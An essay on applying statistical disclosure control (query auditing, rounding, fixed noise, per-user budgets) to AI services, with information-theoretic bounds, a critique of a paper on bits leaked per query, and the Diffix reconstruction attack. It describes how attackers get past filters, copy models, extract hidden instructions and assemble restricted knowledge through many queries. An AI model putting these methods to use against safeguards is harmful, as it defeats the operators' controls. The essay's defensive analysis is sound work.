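# Using statistical disclosure control to limit adversarial optimization through AI interfaces

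## What are statistical disclosure controls, and what would they limit in an AI service?

Statistical disclosure control is a family of methods that let people learn statistics from confidential data while limiting what they learn about any one record. A record is the data an agency holds on one person or firm, such as a person's age, postcode and salary. Census bureaus developed the methods for printed tables. Around 1970, computer scientists took up a harder version of the problem, in which users choose their own questions at a terminal. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for Europe's statistical institutes, describes this version as a database that accepts successive statistical queries and whose combined answers should not let the user infer anything about a specific individual.

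AI services are a little like such databases. A company keeps its model on its own servers, and customers send it inputs and receive outputs, sometimes many thousands of times. Most customers only want the outputs, but a few want something the company means to withhold: an input that its filter will miss, a copy of the model, or dangerous knowledge that no single answer contains. These users also work by combining answers, so a company might borrow the agencies' methods of auditing the questions, coarsening or perturbing the answers, and capping how much each account may ask. Whether that can work depends a good deal on how similar the two problems are.

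### Two totals and one salary

The standard example comes from a 1983 survey by Denning and Schlorer, *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. An electrical engineering department has only one female professor. Its database reports total salaries but not individual ones. A user requests the total for all the professors, then the total for the men, and subtracts to get the woman's salary.

Suppose there are eight professors, seven men and one woman. If a database gives their total salary as $1,012,000 and the men's total as $889,000, subtracting the second from the first shows that the woman earns $123,000. Each answer was a legitimate statistic about at least seven people, and nobody asked the database about her alone.

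Refusing any answer that covers only a handful of people would block a direct request for "the total salary of female professors", but it would not prevent the subtraction. The user adds the seven men to get a group large enough to ask about, then subtracts them again. Denning and Schlorer call a group used in this way a tracker, and it can be as large as the user likes. *Reconstruction Attacks* (Wu, 2021) gives an example in which an employer asks how many employees who joined before a certain date have a stigmatizing medical condition, then asks again with the date moved one day later. The answers are 417 and 418. If only one person joined on that day, the employer now knows that person has the condition.

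Printed tables have the same weakness. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026) gives an example in which one table groups children as 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and another groups them as 0 to 5 and 6 to 10. Anyone can subtract the 0 to 4 count from the 0 to 5 count to get the number of five-year-olds, which neither table publishes.

### Four controls

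The classic classification of defences, in *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989), has four approaches: conceptual, query restriction, data perturbation and output perturbation. The conceptual approach offers frameworks for thinking about the problem but no specific mechanism. Data perturbation alters the stored records before anyone queries them, which an AI company could imitate only by altering the model itself. The controls that carry over most readily to a live service come from query restriction and output perturbation, along with a cap on use, which Adam and Wortmann mention only in passing. These controls are easier to group by what the operator does, although that cuts across the 1989 scheme, which counts suppression as query restriction and rounding as output perturbation.

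With query auditing, the operator checks each new query against earlier ones and refuses it if the combined answers would reveal too much. In the salary example, the database answers the question about all professors and refuses the one about the men. Denning and Schlorer describe a system by Chin and Ozsoyoglu, called the audit expert, that treats every answered total as a linear equation in the unknown salaries. It keeps a matrix with one column per person and refuses a query if answering it would produce a row with a 1 in one column and zeros everywhere else, because the user could then solve for that person's salary. The work per query grows with the square of the number of records, so Adam and Wortmann thought the method suited to small databases. A researcher with an innocent interest in men's pay gets the same refusal as someone trying to uncover one person's salary, and the database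 refuses whichever of the two questions comes second. A cruder rule, refusing any query that shares many records with an earlier one, stops trackers but also stops most research, because statisticians routinely compare a whole with its parts.

Rounding and suppression make the answers coarser. Rounded to the nearest $50,000, the two totals become $1,000,000 and $900,000. The difference is $100,000, so the user can conclude only that the salary is between $50,000 and $150,000. Suppression withholds a figure. A statistician who blanks out the entry for female professors must also blank out the men's total, because otherwise anyone could recover the missing number from the department's total. The Government Analysis Function calls these extra blanks secondary suppression.

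Output perturbation means changing answers before returning them, usually by adding random noise. If the database adds noise with a standard deviation of $20,000 to each total, the noise in the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of about $28,000, so the user learns little about one salary. But if the noise is fresh each time, the user can ask both questions a hundred times and average the answers, which reduces the error in the difference to about $2,800. Fixed noise prevents this because the system computes it from the query, so repeating the query returns the same perturbed answer.

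Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) used a method of this kind for its 2021 census. Each record has a random number, and the sum of these numbers across the records in a table cell helps determine how much ONS adds to or subtracts from the cell's count. The same group of people therefore gets the same noise in every table where it appears. ONS's *Overview of statistical disclosure control* compares this method with a rule that suppresses counts below ten and rounds the rest to the nearest five. On a teaching dataset from the 2011 census, the rounding rule changed over 80% of the counts and introduced about ten times as much total error as fixed noise without a minimum count. The overview still sees a use for the rounding rule on sensitive subjects, because people who see a small count tend to believe they have identified someone, whatever the agency tells them about noise.

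A per-user budget caps the queries, flags or estimated leakage allowed to one account. If each user may have only one salary total per department, no user can subtract one total from another alone, but a colleague could request the second total. Adam and Wortmann do not treat budgets as a class of control, but they report a bound that shows how tight a cap would have to be. If every query must cover at least K people, and no two queries may share more than r of them, a user needs at least 1 + (K − 1)/r queries to work out one person's data. With K = 100 and r = 10, that is eleven queries. They considered bounds of this size too low to hinder a snoop in practice.

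Companies use versions of all four today. Google's Ads Data Hub, for example, lets advertisers query data on who saw their advertisements. According to Google's *Privacy checks in Ads Data Hub*, the service limits how many times a customer may access a given piece of data, removes result rows that cover too few people, and offers a choice between added noise and "difference checks". Difference checks are a form of auditing that compares a new result with the customer's earlier ones. According to Google's *Difference checks*, they can remove results with many users in common even when the results concern different campaigns. Each row must cover about 20 people if the customer chooses noise, or about 50 with difference checks. Google now describes the checks as a legacy alternative and warns that they often remove a lot of data unpredictably.

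Statisticians do not expect these controls to eliminate disclosure. Hundepool and colleagues tell an agency to set the highest risk it can tolerate and then look for the most useful release below that limit. Adam and Wortmann found no single method that prevented both exact disclosure and partial disclosure, where the user gets a good estimate. Under the more modest standard they adopted from the statistician Dalenius, a system exercises statistical disclosure control if it gives users an estimate of the statistic they asked for, but makes them collect many independent samples before the estimate becomes precise. This standard measures security by the number of queries a user needs. People who attack and defend AI services also count queries, which is the main reason to think statistical disclosure control could help those services.

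### What an AI service gives away

An AI service is a function that anyone with an account can evaluate, and how much each evaluation reveals depends on the interface. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that the machine-learning services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned a high-precision confidence value along with the class label. These services gave users score access, which means the interface returns numbers such as class confidences or token probabilities. Label-only access returns only the decision, such as a class name or flagged/not flagged.

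Those services mostly hosted small classifiers. A chatbot returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens it produced, and occasionally refuses a request. A refusal is somewhat like a classifier's label and can also leak information.

Any of these replies may carry an optimization signal, meaning whatever in a service's replies tells an attacker which of two attempts came closer to the goal. Scores make the signal easy to see. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, write f(x) for the margin by which an image classifier prefers the correct class to its strongest rival when given the image x. The attacker succeeds when the margin drops below zero, but cannot look inside the model to see which changes would lower it. So the attacker picks a random direction u, moves the image a small distance μ in that direction, and asks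 again. The quantity of interest is

(f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ

This is the new reply minus the old reply, divided by the step size. It is called a finite-difference estimate, and it approximates the slope of the margin in the direction u. If a step of 0.01 lowers the margin from 0.40 to 0.38, the estimate is −2, so moving in that direction helps the attack. Some attacks skip the division and keep any step for which the difference is negative.

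This works like the salary trick, in which someone subtracts one permitted answer from another. The database user needs only one subtraction to learn the secret, but the attacker on the classifier subtracts repeatedly, using each result to choose the next change to the input. An attack that improves its input step by step using only the service's replies is called a query-based attack. It is harder with label-only access because most small changes leave the label the same, so the subtraction reveals nothing until the input is close to the point where the label changes.

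Qin and colleagues also describe a problem that would be familiar to any statistical agency. The defender must leave normal users' replies mostly unchanged, but has trouble telling which users are normal.

### Three things an attacker may want

An attacker can defeat a classifier or safeguard with one input that works, such as a message that gets past a spam filter or a request that a chatbot answers when it should have refused. The attacker searches for that input by sending queries and learning from the replies. A defender can try to make each reply less informative, by rounding it or adding noise, or to end the search early, by auditing queries or imposing a budget on them.

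Copying a model is different because the attacker needs the copy to agree with the original on most of the inputs that matter, and may not need to search at all. The simplest example in Tramèr and colleagues is logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of d input features, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability. If the service returns that probability to many decimal places, each query in effect gives the attacker one linear equation, so d + 1 random queries will very probably be enough to find the d weights and the constant. Using Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied a stand-in model that they had trained themselves. This took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. The algebra is the same as the audit expert's, but here the attacker solves the equations. No query depended on the reply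 to an earlier one, so a defence that looks for step-by-step improvement would not have detected the attack. For large models, the usual method is now distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher).

Tramèr and colleagues point out that a copy can also help an attacker defeat the original. The attacker can use the copy to search for an input, with nobody rounding the scores or counting the queries, and submit only the finished input to the real service.

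The attacker's remaining goal is to assemble restricted knowledge from permitted answers. Because the service would refuse the whole question, the attacker asks for parts of it that are unremarkable on their own. Adding noise to a score would not help, because the attacker is not trying to improve a score step by step and the leak is in the content of the answers. In 1989, Adam and Wortmann listed a related problem, logical inference, among the new threats, and noted that researchers had studied it for ordinary databases but not yet for statistical ones. Of the four controls, auditing fits best, because the harm comes from the combination of answers. An auditor of salary totals can use linear algebra to determine exactly when a combination reveals an individual's salary. Nobody has an equivalent method for conversations in English, so the auditor has to judge what a set of answers reveals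 when combined.

### How far the comparison holds

The table sets the two vocabularies side by side.

| Term | In a statistical database | In an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One person's or firm's confidential data | No exact counterpart. The nearest are the model's parameters, the point where a filter's decision flips, or a restricted fact |
| Statistic | A count, total or average over many records | One reply: a score, a label, a text or a refusal |
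| Analyst | Someone with permission to ask for statistics | An account holder |
| Snooper | An analyst who tries to learn about one record | An account holder with one of the three goals above |
| Supplementary knowledge | What the snooper already knows about the target | A similar public model, or ordinary expertise in the subject |
| Compromise | The snooper infers a confidential value, exactly or too closely | An input that beats the filter, a close copy of the model, or the assembled knowledge |
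| Information loss | Missing or less accurate statistics | Refusals and worse answers for honest users |

The analyst in this table can be one person or a group. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, treats colluding analysts as a single analyst, and the same reasoning applies to one attacker with several accounts.

The entry for "record" is the weak one because statistical guarantees protect the individual record and deliberately let everything else through, including the facts about the population that the database exists to provide. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. The study may reveal something about a known smoker's health, but they do not count this as a breach of privacy, because the analyst would have learned it even if that smoker had never been in the data. Differential privacy formalizes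 this distinction by guaranteeing that changing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a set factor.

An attacker on an AI service mostly wants population-level facts, meaning properties of the whole model such as where a filter's cutoff lies and how the model behaves across its inputs. A control that fully met statisticians' requirements could protect the people in the training data and still let the attacker learn all of this. The attacks seem to apply to AI services better than the guarantees do, since subtracting answers and solving equations will recover a hidden set of weights as readily as a hidden column of diagnoses. Results about how many accurate answers it takes to expose a secret may therefore hold for AI services even where the promise of protection does not.

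Another doubt is whether honest users could tolerate the controls. In the hospital that Adam and Wortmann use as their running example, statistical researchers may see only aggregates, while physicians can retrieve anything about any patient. The controls apply only to the researchers, who can still do their work. In the salary example, noise of $20,000 is 2% of the department's total and would hardly affect a study of pay across the university, but it is 16% of the one professor's salary. Most customers of an AI service are like the physicians. They want to know whether a particular scan shows a tumour or a particular message is a fraud, so they can't average out the errors over many answers.

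Adding a little noise to a classifier's outputs may hinder attackers without making it less useful to ordinary users. If ordinary inputs lie well away from the point where the label flips, the noise will leave their labels unchanged while swamping the much smaller differences that an attacker relies on. Qin and colleagues designed their defence on this basis. It is hard to see an equivalent for written answers, because adding noise to medical advice, for example, would just make the advice worse.

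## How much can an attacker learn from one answer?

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures the information in a reply, in bits, by how much the reply reduces someone's uncertainty. The answer to a yes/no question provides one bit when both answers were equally likely. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a spam filter blocks every message containing the word "invoice". A truthful answer about whether it does gives the attacker one bit. If the attacker was already 99% sure that the filter blocks the word, the answer gives only about 0.08 bits on average, because it will usually confirm what the attacker expected.

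Entropy is this average. For a yes/no question where one answer has probability q, it is

h(q) = q log₂(1/q) + (1 − q) log₂(1/(1 − q))

This is 1 bit when q is 0.5, 0.47 bits when q is 0.1, and 0.08 bits when q is 0.01. With K equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ K, so a random six-digit code has about 19.9 bits.

Many replies are unreliable or bear only indirectly on what the attacker wants to know. The leakage per query is the information, in bits, that one reply Z gives about the attacker's target T. It equals the mutual information I(Z;T), which is the entropy of T before the reply minus the average entropy that remains after it. If the spam service gives the wrong answer one time in ten, at random, an attacker who began at even odds (1 bit of entropy) is 90% sure after one reply. The remaining entropy is h(0.1), or 0.47 bits, so the reply leaked 0.53 bits.

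A reply can't leak more bits than it contains, whatever the attacker asks. A flagged/not flagged label leaks at most one bit, and a 16-bit score leaks at most sixteen.

### The fewest replies that could be enough

These limits on a single reply also limit a whole attack. Suppose the attacker must finish with one attempt, such as a message sent through the filter, and that any attempt chosen without feedback succeeds with probability at most p. This probability reflects everything the attacker doesn't know about the model. The online essay *Measuring Optimization Power* expresses the difficulty of succeeding as log₂(1/p) bits. If p is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, the difficulty is 40 bits.

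Now let the attacker ask questions first and receive B bits of feedback in total. Each question may depend on the earlier replies. But once the attacker has settled on a strategy, the replies alone decide which question comes next and which attempt comes last. B bits can take at most 2^B different values, so there are at most 2^B different transcripts and at most 2^B different final attempts. The attacker could have written out all of those attempts before asking anything, which makes each of them a blind attempt with a chance of at most p. The attacker wins only if the attempt that goes with the actual transcript works, and that is no more likely than at least one attempt on the list working. Adding up the chances gives

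P(success) ≤ 2^B · p

An attacker who makes random choices along the way does no better, because the bound holds for every way the choices could fall.

Each extra bit of feedback can therefore at most double the attacker's chance of success. With p = 2⁻⁴⁰, 20 bits raise the limit to about one in a million, 30 bits to about one in a thousand, and 39 bits to one half. So the attacker needs at least 39 one-bit replies for a 50% chance of success. With 16-bit scores, the attacker needs at least three, because two provide only 32 bits and limit the chance to 1 in 256.

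Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used this argument to stop data analysts from fooling themselves by checking one idea after another against the same test data. If b bits describe everything an analyst has seen so far, the next analysis can start from at most 2^b different positions, and its chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2^b. They made no assumption about how the data arose. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) also counts the questions in each transcript. If there are 2^b transcripts with at most k questions each, no strategy can involve more than k · 2^b different questions. This covers an attacker for whom every query is also an attempt, and it raises the attacker's total only from b bits to b + log₂ k.

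### Why a real search takes longer

Thirty-nine one-bit replies would be enough only if each one halved the remaining possibilities, which an attacker can seldom arrange. Suppose every query is an attempt to beat the filter, and the service replies "flagged" until one gets through. The attacker sees the same reply every time until then, so the attempts might as well come from a list written in advance. If each attempt has at most a chance p of working, the chance that one of N attempts works is at most N · p. At p = 2⁻⁴⁰, a 50% chance takes at least 2³⁹ attempts, or about 550 billion. Each reply is still one bit long, but the attacker can almost always predict it, so it has almost no entropy.

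Scores are harder to predict than labels, but most of their digits have little to do with the target. A finite-difference estimate gives the attacker the slope in only one of the many thousands of directions in which an image can change. Three scores, like 39 labels, is a lower bound, and an attacker should expect to need far more.

The counting bound is almost useless for written answers. A model that picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to 16.6 bits per token, so three tokens are enough to convey the 39 bits, and a paragraph can convey thousands. A useful limit on what a chatbot gives away has to be based on how much its text reveals about the target, and nobody can calculate that from the text's length.

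The bound also depends on p, the attacker's blind chance of success, which a defender may not know. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a related result for an attacker who does not know the classifier's training sample or the random choices made in training. If this leaves the attacker very unsure where the decision boundary lies, they need many queries to do even half the damage possible with full knowledge. An attacker who owns a similar public model starts with less uncertainty. If practice on that model raises p to 2⁻⁵, or about 3%, four bits of feedback could raise the chance of success to 50%.

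### A limit on the average is weaker

In the counting bound, B is a hard limit on the feedback, whereas a limit on mutual information restricts only the average and so protects much less. For example, a service that reveals a 40-bit secret completely one time in four, and otherwise reveals nothing, leaks 10 bits on average, but the attacker succeeds a quarter of the time. If the service never returned more than 10 bits, the attacker's chance of success would be at most 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. Dwork and colleagues similarly point out that low mutual information does not keep rare misleading results rare. They therefore defined a stricter measure, max-information, which limits how much any output can raise the probability of any dataset.

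*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) proposes a ledger for language models that counts what each answer might reveal about a private document against a budget. It measures this in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and a random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats for an answer, the chance of someone guessing the code is at most 0.34. A hard limit of the same size, 5.8 bits, would allow a chance of about one in 18,000. Budgets add up across answers, so three answers about the same document could use 12 of the 13.8 nats. The ledger therefore has to keep a running total for each document, or a user could extract the contents over many answers.

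### Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure leakage from language models. It claims that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the leakage per query. Doubling the leakage therefore halves the minimum number of queries, while cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

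The researchers tested the claim on seven models: GPT-4o mini (which their tables call GPT-4), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2, and two versions of Llama 4. The three tasks were to extract the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, to get past its safeguards, and to recover articles that the researchers had made it unlearn. The OLMo and Llama models were tested on all three tasks, but GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 were tested only on the safeguards task. An attack on the instructions or articles succeeded if the recovered text scored at least 0.80 on a standard measure of overlap with the original. For the safeguards task, an automatic classifier judged the answer.

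The attacker saw the answer alone or with token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both. In some attacks, which were adaptive, the attacker revised each query based on earlier replies. In another, which was non-adaptive, the attacker rephrased the request until something worked. Every attack stopped at 2,000 queries.

With only the answer visible, the adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries. Token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Kaneko and Baldwin are not entirely consistent about the size of the effect. Elsewhere they put the saving from exposing both signals at roughly tenfold, and in their conclusion they describe a fall from "thousands of queries to tens" for the safeguards task, though they capped every run at 2,000. The cap also hides the hardest cases, because an attack that would have taken 10,000 queries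 appears as 2,000 or doesn't appear at all.

They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. If queries are inversely proportional to leakage, the points should fall on a line with slope −1. The average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and between −0.32 and 0.26 for the non-adaptive attack. They report that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, although their table gives a p-value of 0.039 for one of DeepSeek-R1's regressions. One such value is not very surprising with this many regressions.

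The gap between the two kinds of attack makes sense, because more informative replies don't help an attacker who ignores them. In theory, adapting queries to earlier replies can help a great deal or very little. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (2015) proves that a fixed list of queries can match any finite adaptive strategy, and that the list needs to be longer by at most a factor of the number of distinct queries available. This limits the advantage of adapting when a database permits only a few distinct queries. A chatbot accepts almost any text, so the factor is huge and the theorem puts no practical limit on that advantage.

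Kaneko and Baldwin also varied how randomly the models chose their words. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes a model favour its most likely words, reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of queries, but the slope stayed near −1. They suggest that varied answers expose more of the model's internal state. A simpler explanation may be that a model with more varied answers is more likely to give a bad one by chance if someone keeps asking.

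### Does the proof hold?

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the authors' university in Abu Dhabi, presents the formula as a way to set rate limits and notes that the paper was a Spotlight at the NeurIPS conference. *Spore* (2026), a study of how attackers extract private data, applied the formula to GPT-5.4 and estimated that the model leaks more than one bit per query. But the proof has a mistake that matters to anyone who treats the formula as a guaranteed minimum.

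The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects a guesser's error rate with the uncertainty that remains. Take a yes/no target at even odds. An attacker who guesses it with an error rate of ε can have at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty left, and so must have learned at least 1 − h(ε) bits. If each query supplies at most I bits, then

N ≥ (1 − h(ε))/I

To guess a one-bit target with an error rate of 0.1%, the attacker must have learned 0.99 bits. Kaneko and Baldwin conclude that the attacker must have learned at least log₂(1/ε) bits, where ε is the error rate. Here that is almost 10 bits, which is more than the target contains. They correctly note that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε), but this does not imply that the attacker gained at least that much information.

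The spam service that gives a wrong answer one time in ten is a simple counterexample. If its errors are independent, the attacker can repeat the question and take the majority answer. Nine replies bring the chance of a wrong conclusion below 0.1%. The leakage is 0.53 bits per query, so the formula gives a minimum of 19 queries, more than twice what the attacker needs. Fano's inequality gives a minimum of two, which is valid but too low to be very useful.

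There is a valid route to the log(1/ε) term, through the theory of hypothesis testing. It uses a different measure of leakage, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D. This is the average, when the true answer is yes, of log₂ of the ratio between a reply's probability under "yes" and its probability under "no". For the service that lies one time in ten, D is 0.9 log₂ 9 − 0.1 log₂ 9, or about 2.54 bits. If N replies look much the same under both answers, nobody can tell the answers apart reliably, and a standard inequality makes this precise: the average error is at least ¼ · 2^(−N·D). Rearranging gives

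N ≥ log₂(1/(4ε))/D

In the example, this gives a minimum of four queries, and the attacker actually needs nine. The bound also holds for adaptive attacks if D is the largest divergence that any single query can produce.

D has no upper limit for a yes/no target, whereas mutual information cannot exceed one bit. If the service were always right, D would be infinite and a single query would be enough, but the formula with I would still give ten. The two measures behave more alike when the leak is weak. For a service that is right 51% of the time, I is about 0.0003 bits and D is about four times that. So for a weak leak and a fixed yes/no secret, the number of queries grows in proportion to log(1/ε) and in inverse proportion to I, but with a different constant. Kaneko and Baldwin treat I and D as equal up to a factor of two in the part of their paper meant to show that an attacker can reach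 the bound, but in the example above the two differ by a factor of almost five.

For larger secrets, the formula's estimate is often too low instead of too high. The paper's own version of Fano's inequality implies that an attacker must learn about 38.6 bits to recover a 40-bit string with a 1% error rate, but the formula gives only 6.6.

Another step in the proof fails for secrets of more than one bit when the attacker is adaptive. The proof takes the most that any query could leak at the start of the attack and assumes that no later query leaks more on average. For example, a service might reveal one bit of a 40-bit password per query and return a 10,000-bit document to anyone who submits the whole password. At the start, submitting a guess leaks less than a hundred-millionth of a bit on average, so the most any query can leak at that point is one bit. After forty queries the attacker knows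 the password, and the next query leaks 10,000 bits. A correct version would take the maximum over everything the attacker might come to know. The counting bound avoids the problem because it counts the document at its full length.

It is also unclear what the target T is. In the proof, T is one fixed secret, and every reply gives another clue to it. That fits extracting hidden instructions. When an attacker is trying to get past a safeguard, however, the paper defines T as whether the attempt succeeded, so each attempt has its own T. The first version of the paper also assumed that the pairs of reply and outcome were independent across queries, but the conference version dropped this assumption. If the pairs were independent, no reply could help with the next attempt. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would then need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding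 at least once. That number still grows with log(1/ε), but it doesn't depend on how much each reply leaks.

One could fix this by defining the target as a fixed fact about the model, such as the full set of inputs that get past its safeguard. That target has far more than one bit of entropy, but the attacker needs only one member of the set. The counting bound handles this case directly, because p is the chance that a blind attempt lands in the set.

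The theory also does not support the paper's most striking claim, that even a little disclosure causes a sudden, large drop in the number of queries an attack needs. According to the introduction, an attacker who learns almost nothing needs about 1/ε queries, and any small fixed leak reduces this to log(1/ε). According to the abstract, the first figure is quadratic. The formula gives neither figure, because the number of queries grows without limit as *I* approaches zero.

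### What the slopes show without the proof

The measurements do not depend on the proof. Across seven models and three tasks, attacks that used the replies needed fewer queries when the service showed more, and the number fell roughly in proportion to the estimated leakage. A defender could use this relationship to compare interfaces. It suggests, for example, that hiding token probabilities or reasoning would give some protection against such attacks.

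However, the slopes don't show which of the competing formulas is right. A line with slope −1 would fit log₂(1/ε)/I, (1 − h(ε))/I and, for weak leaks, the bound based on D, because each makes queries inversely proportional to leakage. The formulas differ only in the height of the line and in how that height changes with ε. The regressions relate queries to leakage alone, so they do not test the log(1/ε) term.

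The leakage figures are estimates, because nobody can directly compute the mutual information between a chatbot's text and an attacker's success. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model, RoBERTa with most of its weights frozen, to estimate how strongly the replies were associated with the success labels. They used three methods, each of which gives a lower bound in theory, and kept the highest result, which they call conservative. A low estimate of the leak raises the predicted minimum number of queries, so it is conservative for their finding that no adaptive attack fell below that minimum. But a company that uses a low estimate to set a rate limit may allow too many queries. If the estimate is 0.1 bits and the truth is 0.4, attackers may need only a quarter of the queries the company expects. The highest of the three estimates can also be too high, because each one is noisy.

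If the estimator always found the same fraction of the true leakage, such as a quarter, every point would move sideways by the same distance and the slope would stay at −1. The slope would change if the estimator read some signals better than others. This seems likely, because it received token probabilities as numbers but had to interpret the reasoning as text.

The safeguards task raises a further doubt, because its success label was a classifier's verdict on the answer. Anyone who has the answer can in principle work out the label, so token probabilities or reasoning cannot add any information about it. If the estimate still rises when the service shows them, they may have made the label easier for RoBERTa to predict, or the attacks may have succeeded more often, which changes the label's entropy. An outcome that happens once in a thousand queries has an entropy of 0.011 bits, and one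 that happens once in a hundred has 0.081. Some inverse relation between queries and measured leakage could therefore appear even if the attacker learned nothing from any reply. The flat slopes of the non-adaptive attack are evidence against this being the whole explanation, since they suggest that the estimates changed with the interface even when the number of queries did not.

MBZUAI acknowledges that the leakage figures are learned approximations and that a real service may leak through other channels, such as its response time. It still suggests treating I bits per query times N queries per hour as the attacker's maximum rate of progress. With the estimates available so far, that product is better for ranking two versions of a service than for guaranteeing that either is safe for a given number of queries. The models in the experiments date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the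 thousand, the hundred and the few dozen describe older models.

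## What do the limits proved for statistical databases predict?

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim found a minimum amount of noise that a database must add to its answers to protect anyone, however it generates that noise. They expressed this limit in terms of answers and errors instead of bits, so it can be used without estimating leakage.

### Rebuilding a database from noisy counts

Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether they have diabetes. The attacker already knows everything else about these people and may ask how many members of any group have a secret bit of 1. These questions are called subset-sum queries, because the true answer is the sum of the secret bits in a subset of the people. The database returns the count with some error. A reconstruction attack recovers nearly all the bits from such answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*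 (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the two that Dinur and Nissim found.

In the first, the attacker asks about every possible group. If no answer is off by more than E people, the attacker can recover all but at most 4E of the secret bits. The attacker rejects any guess at the bits that gives a count more than E away from the answer for some group. The true bits are never rejected, so at least one guess remains. Any guess that is wrong about more than 4E people is rejected, because it has either a 0 for more than 2E people whose bit is 1, or a 1 for more than 2E people whose bit is 0. One of the attacker's questions was about exactly those people. For that group, the guess gives a count more than 2E away from the true count, and the answer is within E of the true count, so the guess is more than E away from the answer. With errors of up to 5% of the database, the attacker recovers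 at least 80% of the bits.

A database of 100 people has about 10³⁰ possible groups, so this attack is practical only on tiny databases. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs a number of questions proportional to n, but it works only if the errors are well below √n.

The square root comes from asking about random groups. Suppose a guess is wrong about d people, and the attacker asks about a group that includes each person with probability one half. Some of the d mistakes fall inside the group, and some of those cancel, so the guess's count for the group is typically off by about √d/2 or more. In a database of a million people, a guess that is wrong about a tenth of them is typically off by about 158 or more. A few random groups will rule out such a guess if every answer is within 20 of the truth, but they may never do so if answers can be off by 1,000.

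Dwork and Yekhanin proved a version with explicit constants in 2008, which Dwork and colleagues include in their survey of attacks. The attacker asks 2n carefully chosen questions about a database of n people, with one secret bit per person. If every answer is off by at most αn, the attacker gets at most a fraction 16α²n of the bits wrong. For a million people, the attacker recovers at least 90% of the bits when errors are at most 77, and gets at most 6,400 bits wrong when errors are at most 20.

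The attacker still has to find the bits, and can't test 2ⁿ guesses one at a time. Dinur and Nissim's solution was a linear program, which is a problem of choosing numbers to minimize a linear cost under linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems quickly. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker asks for the counts in many random groups.
2. The attacker gives each person an unknown value between 0 and 1. Allowing fractions makes the problem much easier than insisting on whole bits.
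3. For each answer, the supposed error is the answer minus the sum of the unknowns in that group. The software finds the values that make the total size of these errors as small as possible.
4. The attacker rounds each value to 0 or 1.

Step 3 follows a later version by Dwork, McSherry and Talwar. Dinur and Nissim's program looked for any values that kept every error below a known maximum, but the later version also works when some answers are wildly wrong. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, efficient reconstruction is possible if at least 75% of the answers have small errors, and a slower attack works with 51%.

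### The attack on Diffix

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019) used the linear program against Diffix, a commercial query system from Aircloak. Diffix allowed unlimited queries, and Aircloak advertised it as compliant with Europe's data protection law. Between December 2017 and May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could break it.

Diffix added fixed noise, computed from the text of the query and the records the query covered. It also restricted the query language so that users could not cancel the noise by phrasing one question in many ways. Each extra condition in a query added more noise, and describing a random group usually takes many conditions, so it was hard to ask about one. But Cohen and Nissim found short descriptions that picked out groups random enough for a reconstruction attack.

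Cohen and Nissim tried to learn whether each loan in a table of real bank loans had a particular status. They asked 3,500 questions about a set of 73 loans and received answers with noise of standard deviation 4. The linear program recovered the status of every loan in that set and in three larger sets of 110, 130 and 142 loans. Fixed noise did not prevent this because the attack did not depend on repeating a question. Each query covered a different group, and the errors largely cancelled across the queries. Aircloak later reported that it had fixed the weakness, but Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fix when they wrote.

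They also simulated the attack on databases of various sizes. With 100 people and noise of standard deviation 4, the attack passed 95% accuracy at 1,150 queries and 99% at 2,050. If random errors cancel in the usual way, the number of queries needed for a given accuracy should grow with the square of the noise, so raising the noise from 4 to 6 should raise the number needed for 95% accuracy from 1,150 to about 2,590. This fits another of their simulations, in which 2,550 queries were enough for 95% accuracy with noise of 6 but not with noise of 7.

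These noise levels are not far below √100, or 10, so a database does not become safe when the noise reaches √n. Dinur and Nissim's limit covers even errors chosen to mislead the attacker. Independent random errors are easier to overcome, and an attacker who can keep asking can overcome more of them. Cohen and Nissim found that the size of the database made little difference to accuracy, as one would expect if accuracy depends on the noise and the number of queries.

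### Who can live with an error of √n?

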